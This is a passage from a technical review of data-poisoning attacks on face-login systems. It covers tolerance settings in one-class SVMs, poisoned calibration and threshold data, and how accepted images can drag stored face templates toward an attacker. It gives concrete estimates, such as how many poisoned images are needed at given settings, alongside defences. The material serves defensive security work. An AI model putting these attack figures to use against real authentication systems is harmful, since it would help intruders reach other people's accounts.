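The errors on the validation images were within one percentage point of those on the separate test images in all 16 cells. The validation figures therefore did not exaggerate the damage by much, even though the attacker optimised against those images.

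At ν = 0.20, an attacker without the knowledge to optimise the image would have achieved almost nothing by adding it unadjusted, whatever the training set size. Even at ν = 0.05, the attacker would have raised the error only to between 4% and 9%.

The optimised error follows the weight limit closely. Apart from the two cells that share a limit, only two neighbouring pairs of rows are out of order, and both differences are small. This fits the explanation that the attack works by gaining weight for a single image, and that ν and the number of images defend against it by limiting that weight.

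This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two cells with a limit of 0.222 have different errors. Both have ν*n* = 4.5, but the error is 15.82% with ν = 0.05 and 90 images and 10.94% with ν = 0.15 and 30 images, a gap larger than the standard deviation reported for either cell. The most likely reason is that ν also sets the size of the accepted patch. A higher ν lets the model leave out a larger share of the owner's images, so the boundary starts tighter. In these two cells, the clean models accepted 1.64% of strangers with ν = 0.05 and 0.51% with ν = 0.15.

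Other rows support this. The attacked model accepted 0.76% of strangers with ν = 0.20 and 50 images, and 1.77% with ν = 0.15 and 70 images, where the limit is slightly lower.

The thesis gives contradictory accounts of this effect. According to its description of the system, a higher ν lets in more strangers and a lower ν refuses more genuine images, but its description of the experiment states the reverse. The second account is correct. It follows from the mathematics and matches the results for attacked models, where the share of strangers accepted falls at every step as ν rises. The clean models show the same trend except at 30 images, where the rate rises slightly from 0.35% to 0.51% between ν = 0.10 and ν = 0.15. An operator who relied on the wrong passage would lower ν to improve security and instead make the system much easier to poison.

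All these averages come from one owner, and the results varied a great deal with the strangers. In the group where the attack did best, the weakest setting gave an error of 58.2% on test images, compared with an average of 40.1%. *Fishy Faces* (Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018), the workshop paper on the same attack, also reports an error above 50% for the most successful attacks. Errors this high can occur with a weak setting and an unlucky mix of faces. In the group with the 58.2% error, with ν = 0.20 and 90 images, the average validation error was 1.51% before the attack and 1.49% after it.

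Garofalo's attack maximised the total number of errors, so the 2% figure is not an attacker acceptance rate, and the experiment does not show how easily one chosen person could gain access. The thesis proposes testing this in future work. A high ν should make targeted poisoning harder too, since it also depends on pulling *w* towards a chosen point.

### Refusals hidden in the overall error

With 90 images, raising ν from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the clean error from 2.16% to 1.59%, but this figure can hide a large rise in refusals of the owner. Most of the validation images show strangers, so a drop in the few strangers accepted can outweigh those refusals.

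The thesis does not report the false reject rate or how many validation images showed the owner, but it gives enough information to work out a rough minimum for the rate. The person with the most photographs in the collection had 150. If the owner had 150 and 90 were used for training, the validation set would contain at most 30 pictures of the owner.

With ν = 0.20 and 90 images, an error of 1.59% among 500 images is about eight mistakes. About one is an accepted stranger, and the other seven or so are rejections of the owner. Because at most 30 of the 500 images show the owner, the false reject rate is at least about 24%.

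The same calculation for other settings gives these approximate minimum rates for clean models:

| Training images | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0.10 | ν = 0.15 | ν = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 23% | 24% | 29% |
| 90 | 10% | 14% | 20% | 24% |

These rates are for single images at the machine's default boundary. They would be unacceptable on a phone, and an operator would lower the acceptance threshold before using such a model. OpenFace is also much weaker than current networks. Garofalo cites an accuracy of 92.92% for it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, well below FaceNet's.

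With only 30 images, the model often rejects the owner at every setting in the table, probably because the images show too little of how that face varies. Raising ν from 0.05 to 0.15 in this case barely increases these rejections and cuts the error under attack from 41% to 11%. With 90 images, the same change roughly doubles the rejections.

Comparing results at a single training set size largely removes the effect of how many pictures of the owner there were, but the results are based on small counts. The clean rate for strangers at ν = 0.05 and 30 images was 0.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.86 points, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

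Under attack, too, nearly all the damage came from accepting strangers. At the weakest setting, the model misclassified about 205 of the 500 validation images, and about 190 of those were strangers it accepted. The owner would have been refused about as often as before, and so would have had little reason to enrol again.

At ν = 0.10, increasing the number of images from 30 to 90 cut the attacked error from 23.2% to 3.9% and the clean error from 3.1% to 1.5%. The weight limit depends only on the number of images, so 90 frames from a short video would lower it as much as 90 separate photographs. But similar frames would contain less information about how the owner looks in other light or with other hairstyles, and would probably do less to reduce refusals.

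### Turning the computed point into a picture

The optimised attack produces an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, but a real attacker would need a picture that the network turns into those numbers. Garofalo tested such a picture with ν = 0.10 and 50 training images, in the group of strangers where the attack did best. The computed embedding raised the error to 23%. Garofalo then gradually altered an ordinary photograph of the owner until its embedding came close to the computed one. With the altered photograph in the training set, the error was 21%.

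An operator therefore cannot assume that real images can't produce dangerous embeddings. A human reviewer might not notice such an image either, because it starts from a picture of the right person's face. But 23% was the attack's best result in ten runs. The average in that group was about 16%, and the attack had almost no effect in the worst run.

The altered photograph also skipped most of the login chain, including the camera and the liveness check. Garofalo worked on a 96 by 96 pixel image that the software had already cropped and aligned, and added it straight to the training set. The thesis calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can inject such an image, and suggests that an attacker might instead achieve the same result gradually through template updates.

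Garofalo also did not test the attack against a check that the enrolment photographs match one another, either alone or with a high ν. The two should work well together, because the check limits how far a poisoned embedding can be from the owner's and a high ν limits how much weight it gets. In the simplified case above, a poisoned image with 40% of the weight tilts *w* by 34° if its embedding is at right angles to the owner's, but by only 12° if it is 30° away.

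### More than one poisoned image

The weight limit applies to each image separately, so an attacker can get around it by adding more poisoned images. If these make up a fraction *f* of the training set, together they can carry up to *f*/ν of the total weight. At ν = 0.20, an attacker who supplies 10% of the images can control up to half of the total weight.

At the weakest setting in the experiment, one poisoned image in a training set of 31 could have about 65% of the weight. At ν = 0.20, an attacker would need to add five images to 30 genuine ones, or 14 to 90, to reach the same share. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who can insert only one image, but much less of one for an attacker who controls the connection.

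In the simplified case with two tight clusters, the attacker's face falls inside the boundary once the attacker's images have half the weight, which happens when *f* reaches ν/2. Cole and colleagues replaced half of the enrolment photographs in their experiments, which meets that condition for every ν. Real embeddings are more scattered, so the exact turning point will differ, but no error tolerance can correct an enrolment in which half the photographs show someone else, so the operator has to catch that case by comparing the photographs.

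Garofalo did not run the attack with several images on the one-class machine. The closest result comes from a two-class machine that distinguished two celebrities, with *C* = 1. One crafted image among 30 caused at most ten errors in about 265 validation images, or just under 4%. When Garofalo poisoned up to 15% of a training set of 50, the error reached 14%.

A single image did far less harm here than in the one-class machine with the same number of training images and a low ν. The second person's photographs may have helped keep the boundary in place, which would be a reason to add a fixed set of strangers' faces to each user model's training data. But the validation set contained only the two people in the training data, so it cannot show how such a model would classify anyone else.

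### Regularisation in other small classifiers

Both ν and *C* are regularisation settings, which stop a model from following its training data too closely. An operator who uses a two-class machine, a logistic regression or a small neural network as the user model has to choose a comparable setting.

The results of Xiao and colleagues are a reason for caution about how much this setting can do. Their attacker knew the data and the model fully but could only swap the labels on existing examples. On an artificial data set of 200 points with a curved boundary, swapping 10% of the labels raised the error of a support vector machine from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real data sets, none containing faces, swapping 20% brought the error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. When the labels to swap were chosen by cruder methods, including at random, the error hardly reached 30%.

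Xiao and colleagues chose *C* by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest, but this did not protect the models. They also found that a support vector machine with a curved boundary could be more vulnerable than one with a straight boundary, because a few well-chosen labels can bend the curve. For face embeddings of fixed length, a straight boundary already gives a round accepted region, so this finding is a reason to avoid a more flexible boundary unless it clearly reduces refusals.

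Xiao and colleagues kept the chosen *C* however many labels the attacker swapped. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that experiments with fixed settings like this make models look more fragile than they need to be. In their version of the contest, the defender chooses the regularisation strength λ while the attacker chooses the poisoned points *P*:

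min over λ, max over *P* of *L*(*D*ᵥ, *w*\*), where *w*\* minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, λ, *w*).

Here *L* is the model's loss, *D* is the genuine training data and *D*ᵥ is a small trusted set. The attacker knows what is in *D*ᵥ but cannot change it. Changing the poisoned points changes the fitted model *w*\*, and the defender can respond by choosing a different λ.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and neural networks on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. A fixed λ that was too low left the model easy to poison, and one that was too high reduced its accuracy even without an attack. When they chose λ using the trusted set, its value rose with the number of poisoned points and reduced the harm. Ordinary cross-validation lacks this advantage because the held-out data also contains poisoned points.

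This agrees with Garofalo's finding that stronger regularisation makes small numbers of poisoned points less harmful, until it reduces accuracy too much. It also suggests that an operator should not expect one value to suit every level of threat. A face login system could build its trusted set from a few photographs of the owner taken under supervision and a fixed collection of photographs of strangers.

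For neural networks, the attack could affect the later layers more, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that varying the regularisation strength between layers could help. This may matter to an operator who fits a small network for each user on top of the embeddings.

In earlier results by Koh and colleagues, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention, stronger regularisation sometimes made poisoned points harder to detect as outliers. An operator who screens images and raises ν should therefore test the two together.

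### Lowering the tolerance as images accumulate

Garofalo advises designers to start with a high ν and lower it as the training set grows. The system is most vulnerable soon after enrolment, when it has few images, and a lower ν later should make the system more convenient without weakening security.

The results support the first half of this advice, since with 30 images a high ν prevents most of the damage and adds few refusals. Whether the second half holds depends on how far ν falls. The table compares the starting model, which has 30 images and ν = 0.20, against four choices of ν once the model has 90 images. The refusal rates are the rough minimums calculated above.

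| Training images | ν | Strangers accepted after attack | Owner refused without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 | 2.3% | at least 29% |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.5% | at least 24% |
| 90 | 0.15 | 1.2% | at least 20% |
| 90 | 0.10 | 3.2% | at least 14% |
| 90 | 0.05 | 16.2% | at least 10% |

Lowering ν to 0.15 improves both columns compared with the start. At 0.10, the owner gains more, but the attacked model accepts slightly more strangers than it did with 30 images. At 0.05, the attack succeeds about seven times as often as at the start.

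Lowering ν in inverse proportion to the number of images would keep the weight limit constant, but a lower ν also loosens the boundary. Going from 30 images to 90 would take ν from 0.20 to about 0.07, and the table suggests that the system would then accept noticeably more strangers. To keep the rate of accepted strangers near its starting level, ν could fall only to about 0.12. That figure is interpolated from one owner's results and is best taken as a sign that ν should fall slowly as images are added.

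The advice also assumes that the added images are genuine. If they come from template updates, an attacker may have supplied some of them, and a lower ν means fewer poisoned images are needed to shift the model. Poisoned images that make up 5% of the training set can have at most a quarter of the total weight at ν = 0.20, but can have all of it at ν = 0.05. An operator should lower ν only after adding images from a source at least as trustworthy as the original enrolment.

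Slightly lowering the acceptance threshold after fitting may be a better way to reduce refusals than lowering ν. The tolerance ν affects both the direction *w* and the offset ρ, but the operator can change ρ alone once the model is fitted. A model fitted with a high ν would then keep its low weight limit while accepting the owner's images that had fallen just outside the boundary. It would also admit more strangers, though perhaps fewer than a model with a lower ν would under attack. Garofalo's experiments compare settings of ν only at the default offset, so an operator would have to measure this trade-off on their own users' images.

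## Calibrating scores and choosing the acceptance threshold

Once the user model is fitted, an operator can set the acceptance threshold on its raw score, or convert the score into a probability and require at least, say, 80%. Neither approach repairs a poisoned model, but a badly chosen threshold can make one poisoned image much more harmful. An attacker may also be able to poison the data that the operator uses to choose the threshold.

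### From a score to a probability

A support vector machine's raw score *s* shows how far a face lies inside or outside the boundary, on a scale that varies from one fitted model to the next. Score calibration converts it to a probability. John Platt's method from 1999, which *Calibration Attacks* (2024) lists among the classical ways to calibrate a finished model, uses an S-shaped curve:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*As* + *B*))

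Here *P* is the estimated probability that the face is the owner's. The constant *A* sets how steep the curve is, and is negative if higher scores point to the owner. The constant *B* shifts the curve left or right. To fit them, the software takes faces whose identity is known, labels each one *t* = 1 for the owner or *t* = 0 for a stranger, and finds the *A* and *B* that minimise

−Σ [*t*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ + (1 − *t*ᵢ) log(1 − *P*ᵢ)].

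Confident mistakes add the most to this sum. The fit needs faces of both owners and strangers, so an operator with a one-class machine has to find some strangers' images. A curve fitted to equal numbers of owners and strangers gives correct probabilities only if real logins have the same mix.

A probability cut-off is still a threshold on the raw score. For a cut-off *c*, the system accepts a face if

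*s* ≥ (*B* + ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)))/(−*A*).

Calibration can therefore move the threshold but cannot change which of two faces scores higher. Brown and Russell (2026) point out in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* that this is true of any single rising curve. If poisoning has raised the attacker's scores above the owner's, no values of *A* and *B* will make the system accept the owner and reject the attacker.

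### When the fitting data contains poisoned images

Suppose an operator fits the curve to 200 images. The owner appears in 5 of the 100 images that score −1 and 95 of the 100 that score +1, and the rest show strangers. With only two distinct scores, the best curve passes exactly through the observed shares of 5% and 95%, which gives *A* = −2.94 and *B* = 0. This curve gives a new face that scores 0.3 a 71% probability of being the owner's, so a system with an 80% cut-off refuses it.

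An attacker now adds 20 pictures of their own face, all labelled as the owner and all scoring −1. The owner's apparent share at that score rises from 5% to 21%, and refitting gives *A* = −2.14 and *B* = −0.80. The face that scores 0.3 now gets a probability of 81%, and the system accepts it. The score needed to pass the 80% cut-off has dropped from 0.47 to 0.27, although the classifier has not changed.

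A stricter cut-off reverses the effect, because the poisoned curve is also flatter. At a 99% cut-off, poisoning raises the required score from 1.56 to 1.77, which makes it harder for the owner to log in. An attacker who wants to lock the owner out can do so more directly by causing 20 of the owner's images, each with a score of +1, to be labelled as strangers. The probability at that score then falls from 95% to 79%, so a system with an 80% cut-off rejects the owner's typical image.

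Whether an attacker can distort the calibration curve depends on where the data used to fit it comes from. Garofalo's software used training images, which may be poisoned. An operator who uses live logins, labelled by whether the system accepted them, has a similar problem, since an attacker who gets in once is then labelled as the owner. Fitting the curve to a fixed, trusted dataset prevents this, though the scores may still come from a poisoned classifier.

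*Calibration Attacks* describes a 2023 attack that poisons training to make the model highly confident around one unfamiliar input. A high acceptance threshold would do little to stop an attacker whose own face was that input.

### How a strict cut-off can lock the owner out

Garofalo measured how one poisoned image changed the calibrated probabilities of the two-class machine that told two celebrities apart. The training set had 15 images of each person, which left 135 of one and 130 of the other for validation. The table shows the share of the attacked person's validation images that fell below the cut-off, with that person counted as the owner.

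| Attack image | Cut-off | Before the attack | After mislabelling one image | Highest share during optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 11% | 28% | 39% |
| Second | 85% | 8% | 34% | 52% |

The second attack image made the classifier misidentify only two validation images, an error of less than 1%. Yet with the 85% cut-off, the system would have refused nearly 60 more of the owner's images than before. Many of those images must have been on the correct side of the boundary but close to it, and the attack pushed their probabilities below the cut-off. A strict cut-off can therefore lock the owner out even when the attack reduces accuracy only slightly.

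Much of this damage required no optimisation, since adding one mislabelled image raised the share from 8% to 34%. The first attack image eventually caused seven misclassifications, more than the second did, but it pushed fewer of the owner's images below the cut-off. The share also fell again later in the attack, as more images were misclassified. An attacker who wants a lockout would therefore choose a different image from an attacker who wants as many errors as possible.

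The number of attempts a system allows affects how often the owner would be locked out. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Face ID switches to a PIN after five failed attempts. If the system refused 52% of the owner's images and the attempts were independent, all five would fail in about one login in 26. But images taken seconds apart in the same light are similar, so the real figure would probably be between one in 26 and one in two.

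The experiment does not show how much of the change came from the scores and how much from the curve, because the software refitted both. The curve was fitted to only about 30 images, so it may have been unstable even without an attack. The clean model already refused about 60% of the other person's images at a 95% cut-off, so raising the cut-off that far would have been impractical.

A high cut-off also does not reliably stop altered photographs. In a separate test without poisoning, Garofalo gradually changed one celebrity's picture until the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being the other celebrity, up from 9% for the unaltered picture. The altered picture would have passed a cut-off of 80% or 85%.

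### Whose faces set the threshold

Researchers often set the threshold at the equal error rate so they can compare systems with a single number. Doing so gives equal weight to accepting a stranger and refusing the owner, which are rarely equally bad for a payment app. Most operators would do better to choose the false accept rate they can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and then measure how often the system refuses genuine users.

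To set a threshold this way, the operator scores many pairs of images of different people and finds the score that only the permitted share of pairs exceeds. These people should not include anyone whose images trained the recognition network, because the network has learned to separate those faces and the threshold would come out too low. They also should not appear in the final test. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) uses one group of identities only to set the threshold and another to evaluate it.

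The same study warns that the scores are not independent, because different pairs can share an image. With ten pictures each of 100 people, there are 495,000 pairs of different people, and a target of one in 10,000 allows about 50 to score above the threshold. If most of those 50 come from a few lookalikes, the threshold depends on those few people and is much less certain than it would be if all 495,000 scores were independent.

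The calibration images also need to go through the same software as real login images. When Brown and Russell regenerated one set of embeddings with properly aligned faces, accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild rose from about 82% to 99%. A threshold set before such a change would be unreliable afterwards.

Even a carefully set threshold meets its target false accept rate only on average. In Brown and Russell's test of FaceNet, a curve based on the score alone overestimated the probability of a match for pairs of Asian faces and underestimated it for pairs of white faces. A single threshold therefore accepts false matches between Asian faces at a higher rate. An attacker may also need less poisoning if the network separates members of their group poorly, because their scores start closer to the threshold.

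### Why the measured rate stops holding

A false accept rate is specific to one threshold τ and one user model, so the rate measured on a clean model no longer applies once poisoning has changed the scores. For instance, in Garofalo's one-class experiment with ν = 0.10 and 30 training images, the share of strangers accepted rose from 0.35% to 22.91%.

The operator could raise τ until the measured rate returned to its old value, but the system would then refuse the owner more often. Garofalo plotted the share of the owner's images accepted against the share of strangers accepted at every possible threshold, for three attack images at ν = 0.10 and 50 training images. The weakest attack barely moved this curve, but the average one lowered it significantly, and changing the threshold cannot fully make up for a loss across the curve.

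An easy check is to test every refitted model on a fixed, trusted set of images before using it. With 470 strangers' images, the attack at 30 training images would have raised the number accepted from about 2 to 108. With 20 images of the owner, the cut-off attack would have raised the number refused from about 2 to 10. Changes this large are hard to miss, and refitting from older data would undo them.

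This check would miss an attack like that of Lovisotto and colleagues, which lets in one person and leaves the usual error rates almost unchanged. Resetting the threshold from those rates would not keep the attacker out either. Most systems also use the same threshold to decide which images enter the template, so a loose threshold can let in both the attacker and more poisoned images.

### Poisoned data in the threshold set

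A threshold set at a very low false accept rate depends on only a few images. Suppose an operator has 10,000 strangers' scores and a target of one in 1,000, so that ten scores may lie above the threshold. If an attacker adds ten very high scores labelled as strangers' scores, the threshold has to rise above nearly every real stranger's score to meet the target, and the system rejects the owner more often. If the operator compares each image with 100 templates, a single image could supply all ten scores.

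Lowering the threshold is harder for an attacker who can only add images. Adding 10,000 low scores would raise the number of false accepts allowed only from 10 to 20. An attacker who can alter existing data could get the same effect, doubling the real false accept rate, by changing only the 10 highest scores.

Researchers have studied poisoned calibration data in conformal prediction, where a classifier gives a list of plausible labels instead of one. The method uses the scores of calibration images to set a threshold at which the list contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) calculates how far an attacker can move this threshold by altering at most *k* calibration images, and makes the lists longer to allow for the worst case.

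In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) divide the calibration images into separate groups, set a threshold on each, and include a label only if enough of the groups agree. One poisoned image can affect only one group, so the attacker has to corrupt several groups to change the outcome. They prove limits on the effect of a given number of poisoned images and test the method on general image classification.

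A simple defence for a face login could be to set a threshold on each of nine groups of strangers and use the median. An attacker would then have to corrupt at least five groups to move the threshold outside the range set by the clean groups. Keeping each person's images in the same group would be safer, since one attacker may supply several. But each group has to be large enough to measure the target rate, so nine groups need about nine times as much data as one.

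Scholten and Günnemann also train a separate classifier on each part of the training data and let the classifiers vote. This is less practical for a single user, because 30 enrolment images divided among five models leave only six each.

### Newer calibration methods

Recent work on calibrating face scores has focused on accuracy and fairness. Brown and Russell's method estimates the probability that two images show the same person from the similarity of their embeddings and the midpoint between them, which indicates what kind of faces they are. The calibration curve can then vary across the embedding space without anyone labelling faces by ethnicity or sex.

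With one network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the linear version raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 62.9% to 69.8%, at a threshold that let through one false match in 1,000. With another network on the same data, however, a version using a small neural network lowered that share from 88.7% to 47.0%. Brown and Russell warn that the method needs enough representative data from every region and may not carry over to a new camera or population.

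These methods could also make it easier for an attacker to target particular faces. Platt's curve has only two constants, so poisoned data that raises the probability for one kind of face generally affects others too, and the operator may notice. For embeddings of 512 numbers, Brown and Russell's linear version has 514 constants and their neural network has 527,361. With that many constants, an attacker who can add data might be able to raise probabilities mainly for faces close to their own. No one has demonstrated this attack, so it remains to be tested.

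*TransFIRA+* (2026) uses the same S-shaped curve to decide how much each video frame contributes to a face or body template. This could matter for poisoning because a clear, well-lit picture of an attacker might get a large weight. If one of ten frames has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the template is equivalent to only about 3.6 equally weighted frames by *TransFIRA+*'s measure.

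Nobody appears to have tested calibration as a defence against poisoning in face authentication. Garofalo's experiment showed how poisoning changes calibrated probabilities, but did not compare calibration methods or fit the calibration curve to trusted data. Operators should calibrate to make scores easier to interpret and thresholds fairer, but should not count it as protection against poisoning.

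### Choosing settings on clean and attacked error together

Before fixing the threshold, the operator must also choose the model's settings, such as the error tolerance ν, usually by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation images. This method can fail, as Garofalo's results for 30 training images show.

| ν | Clean error, validation | Clean error, test | Attacked error, validation | Attacked error, test |
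|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.46% | 3.33% | 41.04% | 40.11% |
| 0.10 | 3.09% | 3.33% | 23.22% | 22.41% |
| 0.15 | 3.29% | 3.27% | 10.94% | 10.42% |
| 0.20 | 3.57% | 3.53% | 6.42% | 6.26% |

An operator who looked only at clean validation error would choose ν = 0.10. Raising ν to 0.20 adds half a percentage point to the clean error but cuts the error under attack by almost 17 points. The clean errors are also too close together to guide the choice reliably, since the lowest on the test images is at ν = 0.15. With 50 training images, ν = 0.10 has a clean validation error 0.01 points lower than ν = 0.15, but its error under attack is more than twice as high, at 9.76% compared with 4.50%.

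Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same problem in logistic regression. When they chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation on clean data, poisoning raised the error sharply, much as it did with no regularisation. The error rose less when they chose the strength on a trusted set during the attack. Without an attack, this method performed about as well as using no regularisation.

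An operator can average the two errors, weighted by how often it expects attacks, but if attackers target one account in 10,000, the error under attack hardly affects the average. For ν = 0.15 to be a better choice than 0.10 with 30 images, an error under attack would have to be about 160 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That is plausible if most ordinary errors lead to a second attempt and an error under attack leads to a stolen payment, but few operators could justify an exact figure.

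Setting a limit on refusals avoids having to estimate how common attacks are. An operator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect trusted images of some volunteer owners and of many strangers, and divide the people into one group for setting thresholds, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.
2. Fit a clean model with each setting, adjust its threshold to the same false accept rate, and record how often it refuses the owner. Discard any setting that refuses the owner too often.
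3. Poison the training images, refit each remaining model, and keep its threshold where it was. Record the false accept rate, the false reject rate and the attacker acceptance rate.
4. Choose the setting whose worst result is the least harmful, and check it on the final group with an attack that played no part in the choice.

Using the same false accept rate for every setting in the second step separates the effect of ν from the effect of a stricter default boundary. Garofalo's experiment did not keep the rate the same, so this procedure might lead to a different choice of ν.

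### When the simulated attack is the wrong one

The procedure protects against attacks like the ones it simulates. A setting that works well against Garofalo's single image may work less well against several images or against an attacker who wants access for one person. An operator should at least simulate a mislabelled photograph, an optimised image and the replacement of several enrolment photographs.

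A weak simulated attack can also make a setting look safer than it is. An image optimised against a model with ν = 0.05 may have little effect on one with ν = 0.20, so the attack has to be optimised again for each setting. The results can also depend heavily on the starting image, so each attack has to be run from several. This is too much work to repeat for every user, but an operator can do it once on volunteers and apply the chosen setting to everyone.

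*Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) takes a more general approach for linear support vector machines. It considers all the models that fit the training data almost equally well and chooses settings for the one that does worst on the validation data. The operator decides how far a model's fit may fall short of the best. Tolerating a larger gap makes the choice of settings more cautious but may increase the error on clean data, and nobody can know in advance how much caution an attack will require. The method was designed for scarce data and for test data that differs from the training data, so its value against poisoning is uncertain.

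A trusted validation set also has limits. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that, on two of their three image collections, the error under attack was lower with a smaller set than with a larger one. As they added more poisoned points, the chosen regularisation strength eventually levelled off, so tuning could offset the attack only to a limited extent.

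## Controlling how a template changes during use

In a system that updates its templates, the acceptance threshold also affects how a template changes, because an accepted image can become part of it. Updates keep the system from rejecting its owner more and more often as the owner's face changes, but they also let an attacker change the template by getting a few altered images accepted.

The operator decides whether updates happen automatically or only after the user enters a PIN, and how similar a new image must be to the template. The operator also chooses how many old images to keep, how much weight to give each one, and how to compare a new face with them. In the most detailed published test, the comparison rule made the largest difference early in an attack, and averaging the stored images was safer and more accurate than matching the nearest one.

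### Face ID and Windows Hello

Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways that Face ID updates. After a successful match, it may keep the new embedding if the quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID captures the face again and adds the result to the template. It discards this addition too after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives growing a beard as an example of a change that Face ID adapts to automatically, while shaving off a full beard requires the passcode.

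The time limit matters for security because, if embeddings expire, the attacker has to return and get new ones accepted before the old ones lapse. Lovisotto and colleagues based their experiments on an older version of Apple's guide and kept every accepted image permanently. Apple does not give the number of matches or explain how Face ID compares a new face with the stored embeddings.

Windows Hello lets users decide when to update their face templates. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* advises people to choose "Improve recognition" if their appearance has changed. This scans the face again and adds another template. Windows asks for the PIN before this scan, according to the how-to site Geek Rewind. Most people need to enrol only once per device, but Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* recommends extra enrolments for those who sometimes wear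 certain glasses, whose face has changed a great deal, or who take the device into bright sunlight. The infrared camera produces similar images in most indoor lighting, which removes one reason for frequent updates.

A correct PIN does not show whose face is in front of the camera. A colleague who has watched the owner type it could add their own face, and might still have access after the owner changes the PIN. An iPhone could similarly add the face of the owner's brother if he narrowly fails to match and then types the passcode. In either case, the owner can remove the unwanted face by deleting the face data and enrolling again.

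Enhanced Sign-in Security, which Microsoft turns on by default on Copilot+ PCs, doesn't prevent this, because the real camera sends genuine data even when the person in front of it is an attacker in disguise.

### How far accepted images can move an average

When a user model stores the average of *n* embeddings, which researchers call the centroid, one accepted image at distance *r* moves that average by *r*/(*n* + 1). After *m* such images, all in the direction of the attacker's own face, it has moved by

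*r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *m*)].

Ten new images move the average about 0.67*r* in a template of 10 images and 0.18*r* in a template of 50. These figures assume that each new image is at distance *r* from the current average and always in the same direction, which is the largest shift an attacker can cause if the system rejects images further away than *r*. Genuine updates usually vary more in direction. Ten images at the same distance, each at right angles to all the others, would move the average of a 10-image template by only about 0.22*r*.

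Two embeddings of length 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart. Lovisotto and colleagues, using FaceNet and the average rule, set the acceptance threshold *r* at 0.959. The attacker therefore has to move the average about 0.46, or 0.47*r*, before the system accepts a typical stranger's bare face. By this rough estimate, that takes at least 7 well-placed images when 10 are enrolled, and at least 31 when 50 are enrolled.

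The number of old images the system keeps matters even more when an attacker has to move the template further. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied software that flags network traffic that is far from an average, and their mathematics also applies to face templates. They proved that if the system keeps everything, the number of poisoned examples needed grows exponentially with the distance. If the system instead holds *n* constant by removing one image's worth of the old average at each update, every poisoned image moves the average by *r*/*n*, so the number needed grows only in proportion to the distance.

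| Distance to move the average | Keep all, 10 enrolled | Keep all, 50 enrolled | Hold *n* at 10 | Hold *n* at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 19 images | 87 | 10 | 50 |
| 2*r* | 68 | 323 | 20 | 100 |
| 3*r* | 201 | 964 | 30 | 150 |

Dropping the oldest image at each update can be worse. With 10 images, ten poisoned ones would move the average about 1.6*r*, because each update removes one of the owner's original images until none are left. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored example most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In their simulation, this did worse than removing part of the average when the data had many dimensions, as face embeddings do.

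The owner's own logins slow the attack, provided that they also update the template. Kloft and Laskov show that if the attacker supplies a share *p* of the updates and the owner's images stay centred on the original average, the expected movement can never exceed

*r* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

An attacker who supplies one update in ten can move the average by at most 0.11*r*. To reach the 0.47*r* estimated above, the attacker would need to supply about a third of all updates. These limits hold on average over many possible sequences of updates, so an attacker could occasionally do better. Someone who has the phone for an evening supplies every update during that time.

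### The first attacks on face templates

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied this analysis to faces in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012). They photographed 40 people 60 times each with a webcam and averaged ten images per person. Their system used principal component analysis, an older method that describes each picture by the main ways the training pictures differ. The simulated attacker knew the whole system and could show the camera printed pictures of faces.

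With *n* held at 10, five poisoned images raised the attacker acceptance rate from about 1% to 10–20%, and ten raised it to nearly 50% for most victims. After five images, the system still accepted the owner almost as often as before, but after ten it did so much less often. The attack took far longer when the system kept every image. Enrolling five images per person instead of ten halved the number of poisoned images the attacker needed.

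Biggio and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for updating than for logging in. They set it so that no stranger in their validation images passed, while the login threshold let 1% through. The attack still succeeded because the attacker knew the update threshold and stayed just inside it, but for most genuine users the system never made an update. A stricter threshold still slows an attack. Halving the permitted distance would raise the minimum number of images in the FaceNet example from 7 to 17. But the operator should first check that genuine users' images still pass the stricter threshold.

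*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to users with several templates, other matching methods and attackers with less knowledge. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example where the attacker starts with a photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network. This attack needed more poisoned images than one with full knowledge, but in both cases the attacker had a high chance of getting in after about half of the images. The owner soon lost access, though Roli and colleagues say that using several templates per user would reduce this side effect. That would spare the owner some refusals, but it would also remove the most obvious sign of an attack.

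### Three networks and three comparison rules

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on the neural networks FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 in 2019. They used 400 people from a public collection, half as attackers and half as victims, in addition to the 100 people whose images set the thresholds. They drew 1,000 attacker–victim pairs and used the same pairs with all three networks.

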